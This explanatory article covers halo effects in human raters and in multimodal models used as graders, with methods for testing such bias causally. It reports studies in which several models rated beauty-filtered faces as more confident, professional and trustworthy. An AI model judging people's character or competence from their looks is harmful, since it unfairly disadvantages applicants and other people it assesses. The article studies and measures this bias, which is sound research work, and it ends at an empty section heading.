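# Affective halo effects when multimodal models act as graders and rankers

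## The halo effect in people, and how models are used as judges

The halo effect is a bias in which a favourable impression of one attribute of a person or thing raises judgements of its other attributes, although the first is no evidence about the rest. For example, a handsome stranger seems cleverer than a plain one, and a neatly typed essay seems better argued. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. Most research since then has studied people judging other people, and has most often tested the effect of physical attractiveness, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo.

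Computer models now make judgements of the same kind. Multimodal models take text, images and sometimes video as input, and respond with text or a score. Companies and researchers use them as graders, which score an item on a stated criterion, and as rankers, which order several items or pick one. The items may be job applications with photographs, product listings, scanned documents, or pictures that another model has generated. An employer assessing an applicant's competence does not need a judgement of their face, but the application may include a photograph. Experiments can test whether the face affects the score, and psychologists had designed most of these experiments long before such models existed.

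### Experiments on people

Thorndike's evidence came from the US Army, where officers rated their men separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. If a rater assesses each quality by itself, a man's mark for physique should be a poor guide to his mark for intelligence. But when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, those two marks correlated at +.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Intelligence correlated at +.58 with leadership and at +.64 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook on selecting staff, gives these figures and also reports that, across eight judges, ratings of general ability as an officer correlated on average at +.67 with ratings of flying ability, which is surprising because flying is a highly specialised skill. Thorndike found the correlations "too high and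 too even" to reflect the men themselves. He concluded that the raters had formed a general opinion of each man as good or poor and had let it influence their ratings of his separate qualities.

A correlation between ratings of likability and looks cannot establish that one judgement influences the other. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, described two other ways it could arise. Pleasant people might in fact be better looking on average. Or raters might differ in taste. For example, a football player may like hearty manners and a brawny build, while a drama student may like dry wit and a lean build. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people tend to be lean, both raters' scores will show a correlation between likability and looks, even though they give high marks to different people. Only an experiment can settle the matter, by changing one attribute and testing whether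 judgements of the others change.

Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster ran the best-known experiment on the halo effect of physical attractiveness in 1972. They gave sixty University of Minnesota students, half of them women, three photographs each, showing an attractive, an average-looking and an unattractive person. The students, who were told that the study tested how well they could read strangers, rated each person on 27 traits and predicted how that person's life would turn out. They credited the attractive people with more desirable personalities, better jobs and happier marriages. Parenting was the only area in which attractive people had no advantage. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) recalled the hunch behind the study, that looks matter socially partly because they shape beliefs about qualities people cannot see. The results support the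 hunch, but the students had only faces to judge from, so they were not ignoring better information when they guessed from looks. Nisbett and Wilson considered experiments of this type to demonstrate only a weak halo effect, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge with favourable assumptions.

In 1974, David Landy and Harold Sigall had sixty male undergraduates grade essays, some good and some poor, on a scale from 1 to 9. A third of the men saw a photograph of an attractive woman as the supposed author, a third saw an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. The good essay earned 6.7 with the attractive author, 6.6 with no photograph and 5.9 with the unattractive author. The poor essay earned 5.2, 4.7 and 2.7. Although the essays contained everything the graders needed, the attractive author scored 0.8 points higher than the unattractive one for the good essay and 2.5 points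 higher for the poor one. Compared with the marks given without a photograph, most of the difference was a penalty for the unattractive author rather than a bonus for the attractive one.

Sixty readers is a small sample for a design with two essays and three photograph conditions. All the graders were male and all the essay writers were female, so the result may not carry over to other pairings. Even so, this is the closest classic experiment to what a multimodal grader does. Both involve a stated criterion, an item with enough information to apply it, and an incidental cue, or a feature of the input that the criterion gives no reason to count.

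Nisbett and Wilson tested whether liking a person affects how people judge his looks, rather than the reverse. They filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm, flexible and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, about seven minutes long, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. On the eight-point liking scale, the warm version averaged 5.48 and the cold version 3.18. Substantial majorities found his appearance appealing in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. Students who saw the warm version were about evenly divided on his accent, while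 nearly all of those who saw the cold version disliked it.

The instructor might have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms nearly the same in each. What he said had therefore changed how the students who heard him judged his appearance and mannerisms.

When the experimenters asked some of the students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it had made no difference. In interviews afterwards most stuck to this, a few of them heatedly. The experimenters asked a different group the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. Nisbett and Wilson applied this finding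 to blind review and conflict-of-interest rules, concluding that a judge's sincere assurance of independence is poor evidence that the judge is independent.

Researchers who call the halo effect "affective" claim that it comes partly from liking the person, not only from a belief that good-looking or friendly people tend to be capable. Nisbett and Wilson credited Thorndike with this view, though ratings don't record the feelings behind them, and psychologists have competing theories of how mood affects judgement.

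### An uneven effect

The slogan from the 1972 study, "what is beautiful is good", is too broad. Eagly and colleagues (1991) pooled the experiments on the attractiveness stereotype and found a moderate average effect that varied a good deal between studies. Much of the variation depended on the trait being rated. Attractive people had their largest advantage in ratings of social competence, a middling one for intellectual competence, adjustment and potency (roughly, forcefulness), and one close to zero for integrity and concern for others. Eagly and colleagues favoured the explanation that people hold informal theories about which traits go together, and that these theories link beauty much more strongly to being good company than to honesty. Dion came to a similar view, that looks mainly affect beliefs about a person's social ease.

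A recent failure to find the effect fits this pattern. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025) gave 302 psychology students a realistic account of a student accused of plagiarism, next to a photograph of an attractive or an unattractive face. The faces differed by about two standard deviations in rated attractiveness, but ratings of guilt, the right punishment and the seriousness of the offence differed by 0.05 standard deviations or less. A smaller study of 42 academic psychologists, who judged a researcher accused of massaging data, also found no effect of looks. The design may have contributed to the null result among students, since 274 of the 302 were women and the face was no longer on the screen when participants entered their ratings. Makin and colleagues also worry that if researchers publish the halo effects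 they find but not their null results, readers will think the effect is more dependable than it is.

Another weakness of older experiments was that the attractive and unattractive photographs usually showed different people. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a beauty filter, software that smooths skin, removes wrinkles and reshapes the eyes, nose and chin. They applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people of varied age, sex and ethnicity, which gave them two versions of each face. Each of 2,748 raters scored ten faces on seven-point scales. No rater saw both versions of the same person, and the researchers did not tell the raters about the filter. The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating for 96.1% of the people and lowered it for none.

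The same people also got higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness with the filter applied. In the table below, the slope is the number of points a trait rating rises across faces for each extra point of attractiveness. The last column is calculated from the fitted lines and mean attractiveness, which was 3.57 for the original faces and 5.01 for the filtered ones.

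| Trait | Slope, original faces | Slope, filtered faces | Approximate average rise with the filter, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

Ratings of sociability rise more than twice as much as ratings of trustworthiness, which is roughly consistent with the 1991 review. The drop in the slope for intelligence is more surprising. Differences in attractiveness accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived intelligence among the original faces, but less than 4% among the filtered faces. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that beyond a certain level, extra attractiveness adds little to perceived intelligence. They suggest that filters might therefore weaken the bias. That could be true where everyone uses a filter. Where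 only some people do, they are still rated higher than they would be without one, and presumably higher than people who don't use one.

The experiment does not completely isolate attractiveness, because a filter that removes wrinkles may make a face look younger as well as prettier. Raters also found the women more attractive than the men but less intelligent, and the gap was wider after filtering, so being attractive does not cancel other stereotypes. Researchers have since shown the same filtered faces to multimodal models.

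### How a multimodal model takes in an image

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. An image encoder has to turn a photograph into vectors too before the model can answer a question about it.

The best-known image encoder is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each outputs a vector. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a large batch of image-text pairs and adjusts the networks so that each image's vector moves closer to the vector of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. After training, a photograph of a dog on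 a beach has a vector close to that of the words "a dog on a beach". The closeness of the two vectors roughly measures how well a picture and a description match, so CLIP can serve as a simple grader on its own.

In a common type of multimodal model, the encoder cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each one. A picture 336 pixels on each side, cut into squares 14 pixels on each side, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. A small network converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the written question as one sequence and produces its answer token by token. Developers train the combined system on images paired with questions and answers. Many newer models have a different encoder, or learn from images and text together from the start, but they get from picture to answer in a similar way.

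In this design, the encoder usually processes the image alone, before the model receives the question. It passes whatever it captures of a face, the lighting or the typeface to the language model, whether or not those details are relevant. An instruction to judge competence and ignore appearance adds text to the input but doesn't remove the information about appearance. The model may have learned in training to give such an instruction a lot of weight or very little, and we can't determine which from the architecture.

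### Scoring one item or choosing between two

One of the two basic ways to get a verdict from a model is pointwise scoring, in which the user submits one item and a criterion and asks for a number, such as how well an image matches its prompt on a scale from 1 to 10. The simplest method uses the number the model writes. A finer method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 60% to "7" and 40% to "8", the score is 7.4.

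In pairwise choice, the user submits two items and asks which is better. The model doesn't need to keep to a consistent scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten items make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so for long lists developers usually compare only some of the pairs and infer a ranking from those. They also have to run each pair in both orders, since a model's choice can depend on which item comes first.

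Scoring and pairwise choice respond differently to an incidental cue. Suppose an attractive photograph adds 0.2 points to a grader's assessment of an applicant. Two applicants who would otherwise tie might then stand at 7.1 and 7.3. With whole-number scores, both get a 7 and the cue has no visible effect, but in a pairwise choice the second applicant wins. If one applicant is two points ahead on merit, the same cue changes nothing in either format. The share of choices that a cue flips therefore depends heavily on how close the pairs were to begin with, and an experimenter who tests near-ties can get a large percentage from a small influence. Because points and flipped choices are not on a common scale, it takes some care to tell which of two studies found the larger effect.

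### Reward models

A reward model gives an output a score that estimates human preference. Developers of image generators use these scores to discard poor images, pick the best of several attempts, compare generators, or train a generator to produce images that score higher. The model scores one output at a time, but developers usually train it on pairwise choices, because people find it easier to say which of two images they prefer than to give consistent marks out of ten. A typical data set contains many thousands of these choices, each between two images generated from the same prompt.

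To get from choices to scores, developers commonly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give image A the score r_A and image B the score r_B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B - r_A))

where exp is the exponential function. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, exp(1 - 2) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and a reward score has no meaning except in comparison with other scores from the same model.

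The reward model is a neural network, often built on CLIP or on a larger multimodal model, that takes a prompt and an image and outputs a score. For each pair in the data, training computes the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice, then adjusts the network to raise that probability. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of this probability. In the example above, the error is 0.31 if the person chose A, as the scores predicted, and 1.31 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice leads to a larger correction. After many such corrections, the network can score images that nobody has compared.

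The data record which image a person chose but not why. Suppose two images follow the prompt equally well, and people pick the one with the prettier face 73% of the time. A model that fits those choices will score that image about one point higher. Whenever developers use the score, that point counts as much as a point for following the prompt.

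## What counts as a halo effect in a model, and how to test for one

A grader can give attractive applicants higher marks without responding to their looks, because those applicants may also be younger, have sent sharper photographs, or have better qualifications. As with human raters, only an experiment can show whether looks affect the marks. The experimenter changes the applicants' looks, keeps everything else the same, and runs the grader again on the same criterion.

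### A definition by intervention

Take a set of job applications and a cue that the experimenter can switch between two versions, such as a photograph with and without a beauty filter. The two versions of one application form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ, as nearly as the experimenter can manage, only in the cue under test. Write s_k(x, 1) for the score that application x gets on criterion k with the filter, and s_k(x, 0) for its score without. The effect of the cue is the mean difference across all the applications:

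τ_k = mean of [s_k(x, 1) - s_k(x, 0)]

If the average competence score is 6.9 with the filter and 6.6 without it, τ for competence is 0.3 points. For a ranker, the equivalent is the change in how often an item wins when only its cue changes.

Statisticians call τ an average treatment effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study reward models that score text. The paper explains that simply comparing average scores can mislead. If the negative reviews in a test set also have more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will seem to penalise negativity. For several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a much stronger preference for length than the causal estimate did.

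A τ clearly different from zero shows that looks change a verdict. To count as a halo effect, the cue must also make the model judge several unrelated attributes more favourably. A filter that raises scores for competence, honesty and diligence produces a halo. If it raises only the competence score, the model may have learned one narrow association, as people do with spectacles and intelligence. If it raises competence and lowers honesty, the effect is better called a stereotype. People hold similarly mixed beliefs about beauty. Gulati and colleagues, in their study of filtered faces and human raters, cite earlier evidence that people judge attractive strangers to be vainer and more materialistic. An experiment that measures only virtues would miss these negative judgements.

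Asking about faults also helps distinguish a halo from a general rise in scores, since some graders may write higher numbers for any trait when the cue is present. Such a grader would raise its score for "unreliable" as well as for "diligent", whereas a halo should lower the first and raise the second.

*Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its tests of seven multimodal models on the filtered faces. It counts any statistically significant difference between the answers for filtered and original faces as an attractiveness bias, and calls it a halo effect if the filtered faces get the positive trait more often. It tests each trait separately, so an effect on one trait is enough to count as a halo effect. Requiring an effect on several traits is stricter, and closer to Thorndike's idea of a general opinion that colours separate judgements.

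### Why correlated scores can't settle it

Many later researchers measured halo as Thorndike did, from the correlations among one rater's scores, but those scores may correlate because the qualities themselves do. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous halo*, distinguished true halo, the real correlation between the qualities, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that the rater's errors create. In *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann likewise found it hard to separate a halo in consumers' ratings of a brand from the natural correlation between its attributes.

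A simple model makes the difficulty exact:

s_k = t_k + λg + e

Here t_k is a person's true level on quality k, g is the rater's general impression of the person, λ is how strongly that impression affects each score, and e is random noise. Suppose the true levels and g are all independent of each other, each has a variance of 1, λ is 0.5, and there is no noise. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Any two scores share only the 0.5g term, so their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The halo has created this correlation between scores for unrelated qualities, but a rater with no halo would produce the same 0.20 if the qualities really correlated at 0.20. The scores alone could not distinguish the two raters.

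Noise can make the correlation between scores lower than the true correlation between the qualities, even when there is a halo effect. If the qualities correlate at 0.5, λ is still 0.5, and each score includes noise with a variance of 1, the covariance between two scores is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the variance of each is 2.25. The scores then correlate at only 0.33, so the rater appears to separate the qualities too sharply, even though a general impression affects every score. Several studies had already reported this "negative halo error" when *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) presented a causal model to explain how correlations could suggest it where positive halo was present.

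Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that researchers had no agreed definition of halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, argued that every major element of the standard account was wrong or doubtful, including the assumptions that halo inflates correlations and that it does harm. They asked applied researchers to stop using halo indices as outcome measures. Their distrust of correlations is supported by an earlier experiment, reported by Murphy and Reynolds (1988) in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* People rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities shown were actually correlated. Only extreme differences in these true correlations had much effect on the correlations in people's ratings.

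Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, quote a 1993 conclusion that the two kinds of halo can't be separated in most field settings, and argue that this no longer holds in general. Their method relies on some criteria being harder than others. If examinees usually do worse on grammar than on completing the task, a careful rater's marks will differ between the two, while a rater with only an overall opinion will give similar marks for both. Among 12 raters of essays in German, the method identified three who may have been marking from an overall opinion. However, the model with a halo term fitted the data no better than the one without, and the method doesn't work when all the criteria are equally hard.

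Researchers can also assign each quality to a different rater. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai and colleagues (2015) tried this with student writing and found signs that it reduces illusory halo. Hiring separate human raters is expensive, but a model can cheaply score each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls partly for this reason. Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, but if every call includes the applicant's face, it can still influence every score.

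Work on language models that grade text shows that the correlational method is fragile. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score Portuguese essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies were high, but mostly reflected real differences in ability. After a statistical adjustment for ability, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained people scoring a different set of essays in English, which suggested that the models had the larger halo. But when Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, using the same categories, the typical model had a lower figure than either human rater on both essay sets. The human raters' figures had risen from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, solely because the adjustment now included the models' scores.

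Changing the photograph avoids most of this argument, because it changes the general impression g and leaves the true qualities t_k alone. If a filter raises g by 0.4 and λ is 0.5, every score rises by 0.2, however strongly the true qualities correlate. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found that the amount of halo error did not depend on the amount of true halo, which supports treating λ as a separate quantity. A single λ for all attributes is still too simple. Looks affect people's judgements of sociability much more than their judgements of honesty, so an experimenter should report τ for each attribute separately.

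### Other reasons a score might change

Counterfactual pairs remove the differences between applicants, but the experiment can introduce new ones.

An experimenter has to run each pair of candidates in both orders and also check the wording, because studies cited in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the framing of a prompt can also change a model judge's verdict. Forced-choice questions about one person need similar care. For *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati and colleagues asked whether a person was confident or insecure. They varied the order of the two options and, separately, the order of the letters in the instruction to answer "(a) or (b)", then averaged over the four resulting wordings.

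If an application with a photograph scores higher than the same application without one, the grader might be responding to the face, or it might reward any image, perhaps because the application looks more complete. A third version with an average-looking face or a plain grey rectangle helps separate the two explanations.

Demographic bias can make a verdict depend on a person's apparent sex, age or race. Comparing two versions of the same person's image controls for most of this, as long as the edit does not also change how old or feminine the person looks.

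**Side effects of the edit.** A beauty filter changes more than attractiveness. In earlier measurements by Gulati and colleagues with human raters, the filter made people look 5.9 years younger on average, with a difference of 11.0 years for middle-aged people and 2.3 for young adults. It also raised femininity ratings by 0.98 points out of 7 for women and 0.35 for men. These results are hard to reconcile with *Beauty and the Bias*, which describes its pairs as differing only in attractiveness, "with minimal confounds". The filter may also alter skin tone and the sharpness of the picture.

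The human ratings give some support for using the filter, since attractiveness predicted judgements of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness better than apparent age or gender did. But a model may weigh the same features differently from people. If a model estimates a 48-year-old woman's age as 37 and therefore rates her as more energetic, it has an age bias, and developers who treat it as an attractiveness halo would correct the wrong thing. Mediation analysis can estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement such as apparent age, though it requires its own assumptions.

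Using several edits with different side effects is safer than using one. An experimenter might apply a filter to one set of faces and make-up to another, then add a sham edit that doesn't make anyone better looking, such as smoothing the background or recompressing the file. If scores rise with every real edit but never with the sham, attractiveness is the most likely cause.

Reber and colleagues found a way to cancel some side effects of rewriting text. They asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of each film review, but it also corrected the spelling. To test how much this mattered, they added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The reward model's score for one review rose from -7.6 to -5.6, which wrongly suggested that opening vowels lower the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score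 stayed at -5.6. Both rewrites had corrected spelling, so comparing them shows that the opening letter has no effect.

The equivalent for photographs would be to edit a face to look more attractive, edit the result back towards the original, and compare the two edited versions. This works if both edits have the same side effects and those side effects add a constant amount to the score. Compression and slight blurring might meet those conditions. Changes in apparent age probably would not, since one edit removes wrinkles and the other restores them.

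The mean effect also depends on the faces in the sample. The filter most helped the people raters had initially found least attractive, so a set of plain faces will show a larger average effect than a set of good-looking ones, even with the same model and question.

### Hard cases

Editing a cue can show that the cue changes a grader's verdict, but not whether it should, because a grader that correctly uses the cue as evidence will also respond to the edit. Whether the cue is incidental depends on the grading criterion and on what else the input contains.

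When an agency is choosing fashion models for a catalogue, looks are one of its criteria, so a higher score for a better-looking candidate is correct. If the same photograph also raises the candidate's score for punctuality, that increase is a halo effect. *Beauty and the Bias* includes eight pairs of jobs, such as model and make-up artist, chosen because looks matter more in one than in the other. A significant effect on those questions may be a reasonable use of the photograph.

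A tidy portfolio is relevant evidence of a graphic designer's ability, since spacing and typography are skills the employer is paying for. For a programmer, its relevance depends on what the portfolio contains. If it includes code, a grader can judge the code directly, and the page layout should not affect the score. If it only describes past projects, a tidy layout might be weak evidence of care, so a slightly higher score would be defensible for conscientiousness but not for knowledge of databases.

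A smile in the photograph on an application for a sales job is harder to classify. Sales staff have to be pleasant to strangers, but one smiling photograph is weak evidence of how an applicant will behave over a working week, because almost anyone can smile for a photographer. If the smile slightly raises the applicant's score for "friendly", it is debatable whether that is a halo effect, and the employer could settle this by stating whether the photograph counts. If it raises the score for "accurate with figures", that is clearly a halo effect.

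Good lighting in a product photograph reflects the photographer's skill, but it also lets a grader see details such as the stitching on a bag, so a higher score could come from better information. An experimenter can test this by relighting photographs of bags with and without visible faults. If lighting affects scores by revealing detail, the faulty bags should lose points as their faults become clearer. If they gain points too, the lighting is acting as an incidental cue. To call that a halo effect, the experimenter would also need to find higher ratings for attributes such as durability or the seller's reliability.

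Some cues carry a little information on average, and attractiveness may be one. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of multiple mini-interviews, cites research that found small real associations between attractiveness and qualities such as social competence, though far weaker than raters' shared beliefs suggest. It also repeats Murphy and colleagues' point that an accurate overall impression can improve specific ratings, so removing it may do harm. For academic ability, however, it describes evidence that the attractiveness of university students' faces correlated strongly with how well raters expected them to perform, but not with how well they actually did.

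### When a small shift matters

Even a mean effect of 0.2 standard deviations of the candidates' scores can become a substantial advantage when a ranker picks only the top few. The table gives an applicant's chances of making the cut before and after a rise of this size, with everyone else's scores unchanged. The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the applicant is, on merit, as likely as anyone else to make the cut.

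| Share selected | Chance without the cue | Chance with the cue | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 58% | 16% |
| Top tenth | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Top hundredth | 1% | 1.7% | 67% |

For the top tenth, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With a rise of 0.2, an applicant needs to score only 1.08 above the mean on merit, and about 14% of a normal distribution lies above that point, compared with 10% above the original cut-off. The relative gain grows as the cut-off rises, because the tail of the distribution thins faster there. A company that interviews ten people out of a thousand should therefore worry about shifts that would hardly matter to one that interviews half of them.

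The share of applicants with the cue also matters. Nobody gains if everyone's score rises by 0.2. But if only half of them get the rise and the company takes the top tenth, about 11.7% of the favoured half get through, compared with 8.3% of the rest. The favoured half then gets 59% of the places.

Studies of models often report the number of scenarios with a statistically significant effect instead of the size of the shift. *Beauty and the Bias* found an attractiveness bias in 83.8% of its 91 scenarios, averaged over the seven models. A scenario counts if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 1% of the time if the filter had no effect. One model's rate of choosing the stereotyped option rose from 0.88 to 0.95 in one scenario and from 0.40 to 0.69 in another. Both scenarios count equally, although the second shift is about four times as large as the first.

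The count also depends on the sample size. With 462 faces in each group, a difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations passes the 1% threshold in an ordinary comparison of two averages. With 46 faces in each group, the difference must be about 0.54, and with 46,200, about 0.017. A researcher could therefore raise the percentage of "biased" scenarios by adding photographs, without changing the model.

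Gulati and colleagues drew some of the traits in their scenarios from a list of 374 words, picking those closest in meaning to terms such as "beautiful" and "ugly" because these were the most likely to show a bias. That is a sensible way to look for an effect, but the resulting 83.8% does not estimate how often looks would change a model's verdict on a question an employer might ask.

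## Character judgements from faces

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati and colleagues tested whether models respond to beauty as people do. They reused the 462 faces from their study of human raters, with and without the beauty filter. Everyone pictured wears the same clothes and has a neutral expression, against a plain background. Three hundred of the faces come from the Chicago Face Database, with equal numbers of men and women from six racial groups. The other 162 come from FACES, which contains young, middle-aged and old adults.

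### How the beauty-filter experiment worked

Seven multimodal models answered 91 two-option questions about each picture, with no way to abstain. Thirty-nine questions were about the person's job, such as "doctor" or "nurse", 41 were about traits, and 11 were about circumstances, such as being rich or poor. Only 33 of the trait questions can reveal a halo effect, because they pair a plainly good option with a plainly bad one, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy".

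The researchers put each question in four orders and ran each version with three random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choice among likely words. That gave 12 answers to each question about each picture, and 91 × 924 × 12 × 7 = 7,063,056 answers in all. For every question they designated one option, which was the good trait in the 33 questions above, and calculated what they call an order-invariant score:

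φ(x) = (answers about picture x that pick the designated option) / 12

If a model calls a man confident in nine of 12 answers, his score is 0.75. If a model always answered "(a)", every picture would score 0.5, so this habit can't be mistaken for a response to beauty.

To compare the two sets of pictures, Gulati and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which works with ranks instead of the scores themselves. It lines up all 924 scores for one question from lowest to highest and finds the average rank of the filtered pictures and of the originals. If the filter makes no difference, both averages should lie close to the middle rank, 462.5. For two groups of equal size with no tied scores, the test statistic is

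H = 12d² / (N + 1)

where N is the number of pictures and d is the distance from each group's average rank to the middle. Chance alone would produce an H above 6.63 less than 1% of the time. With 924 pictures, a gap of about 45 places between the two average ranks is enough to reach that value. The test treats the two sets as if they showed different people, which throws away the pairing. That usually makes a test less sensitive, so it gives no reason to doubt the effects that the researchers found.

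### How far the filter moved the answers

The filter made a significant difference to 92.6% of the 33 good-or-bad questions and 83.8% of all 91 questions, averaged over the seven models. These figures are from the published paper's results section and table. Its abstract gives higher figures of 94.8% and 86.2%.

The sizes of the changes are more informative. The first two columns of figures in the table below show average scores for Alibaba's Qwen2 model. The last column shows the average change across all seven models, calculated from the scores Gulati and colleagues list for each trait.

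| Options | Qwen2, original faces | Qwen2, filtered faces | Average change, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or insecure | 0.40 | 0.69 | +0.35 |
| Professional or amateur | 0.36 | 0.72 | +0.30 |
| Outgoing or shy | 0.30 | 0.49 | +0.21 |
| Friendly or hostile | 0.61 | 0.77 | +0.21 |
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 0.64 | 0.78 | +0.16 |
| Ambitious or lazy | 0.54 | 0.72 | +0.15 |
| Focused or cheating | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.05 |
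| Honest or sleazy | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Obedient or unruly | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Across the 33 questions, the average change was 0.16, or about one answer in six. It ranged from 0.12 for Molmo to 0.20 for Pixtral. Ranking the models by their number of significant results can be misleading. Phi-3.5 had the fewest, 28 out of 33, but its average change of 0.19 was the second largest. Very small differences can also be significant, as when Qwen2 called 98% of original faces and 99% of filtered ones "accepting" rather than "racist".

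Looks strongly affect whether the models describe a person as confident or sociable but have very little effect on whether they describe the person as honest, much as Eagly and colleagues found when they pooled the experiments on people. Part of this resemblance may come from the answer options offered. Qwen2 almost never chooses the option that someone is cheating, so its score for "focused" has no room to rise. Google's Gemma chose that option more often, and its score for "focused" rose from 0.59 to 0.75 with the filter.

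Only four of the significant differences went against the filtered faces. DeepSeek called these faces honest, obedient and peaceful less often, and Qwen2 called them peaceful less often, in each case by no more than 0.04. The 92.6% includes these four results. Without them, 210 of the 231 tests, or 91%, significantly favoured the filtered face.

These results meet the stricter definition of a halo effect, in which one cue improves judgements of several unrelated attributes. They also rule out a general tendency to give higher marks, because a model that chooses "diligent" must reject "uncivilized". But some of the 33 questions are weak evidence, because "chic" and "neat" describe how a person looks, and "happy" and "relaxed" describe an expression, which a filter may alter when it reshapes the eyes. The changes in "ambitious", "creative" and "professional" are harder to explain by appearance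 or expression.

### Forced answers and missing truths

A person asked to call a stranger lazy or ambitious from a photograph might reasonably refuse, but Gulati and colleagues gave models no neutral option. They left it out because neutral answers would have made the bias harder to measure, and they argue that people who use general-purpose models expect an answer. Their design shows which way a model leans when it has to answer, but not how often it would bring up a person's character unasked or how many of the differences would disappear if "can't tell" were available. A developer who wants a score for every applicant also forces an answer, so the format is closer to grading than to ordinary conversation.

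Nobody knows which of the 462 people are really confident or trustworthy, so the experiment can't measure accuracy. It can still reveal errors, because smoothing a man's skin with software doesn't change how honest he is. If a model calls him honest in one picture and sleazy in the other, at least one of the answers is wrong. But the experiment can't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low overall. For example, Gemma chose "professional" over "amateur" for an average of 10% of the original faces and 54% of the filtered ones, and either figure could be closer to the truth.

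The models were small, with 4 billion to 13 billion parameters, and size made no obvious difference within that range. The two largest, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5, had average changes of 0.20 and 0.16, while Phi-3.5, with 4.2 billion parameters, had 0.19. The range is too narrow to predict the behaviour of much larger models. Gulati and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-4 because the licences for the photographs forbid sending them to such services, and because GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about a picture of a single face.

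### Gender, age and race

In the same answers, the pictured person's gender made a significant difference on 76% of the 91 questions, age on 69% and race on 62%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that attractiveness matters about as much as these demographic variables, but the percentages are a poor basis for the comparison because they depend on sample size. The tests for attractiveness and gender used all 924 pictures, while the race test used 600 and the age test 324.

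Judging by the scores, gender can matter much more than the filter. When choosing between "aircraft pilot" and "flight attendant", Pixtral picked "pilot" in 77% of its answers about men and 6% of those about women. The filter's largest effect on any of the 33 trait questions was 50 percentage points.

The filter affected all seven models' judgements of women more than their judgements of men. The models may care more about women's looks, or the filter may have changed women's faces more. Human raters' femininity scores support the second explanation, since the filter raised them by almost three times as much for women as for men. The effect also tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for old people. The filter reduced middle-aged people's apparent age the most, so the models may have been responding partly to how young people looked.

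The filter also changed the models' other biases. In five of the seven models, the gap between answers about men and women was wider for the filtered pictures. Differences between racial groups shrank in three models, and differences between age groups shrank in one. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters make faces from different groups look more alike. If so, a company that encouraged applicants to use filters might reduce racial or age bias but increase gender bias.

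### Judgements by commercial models

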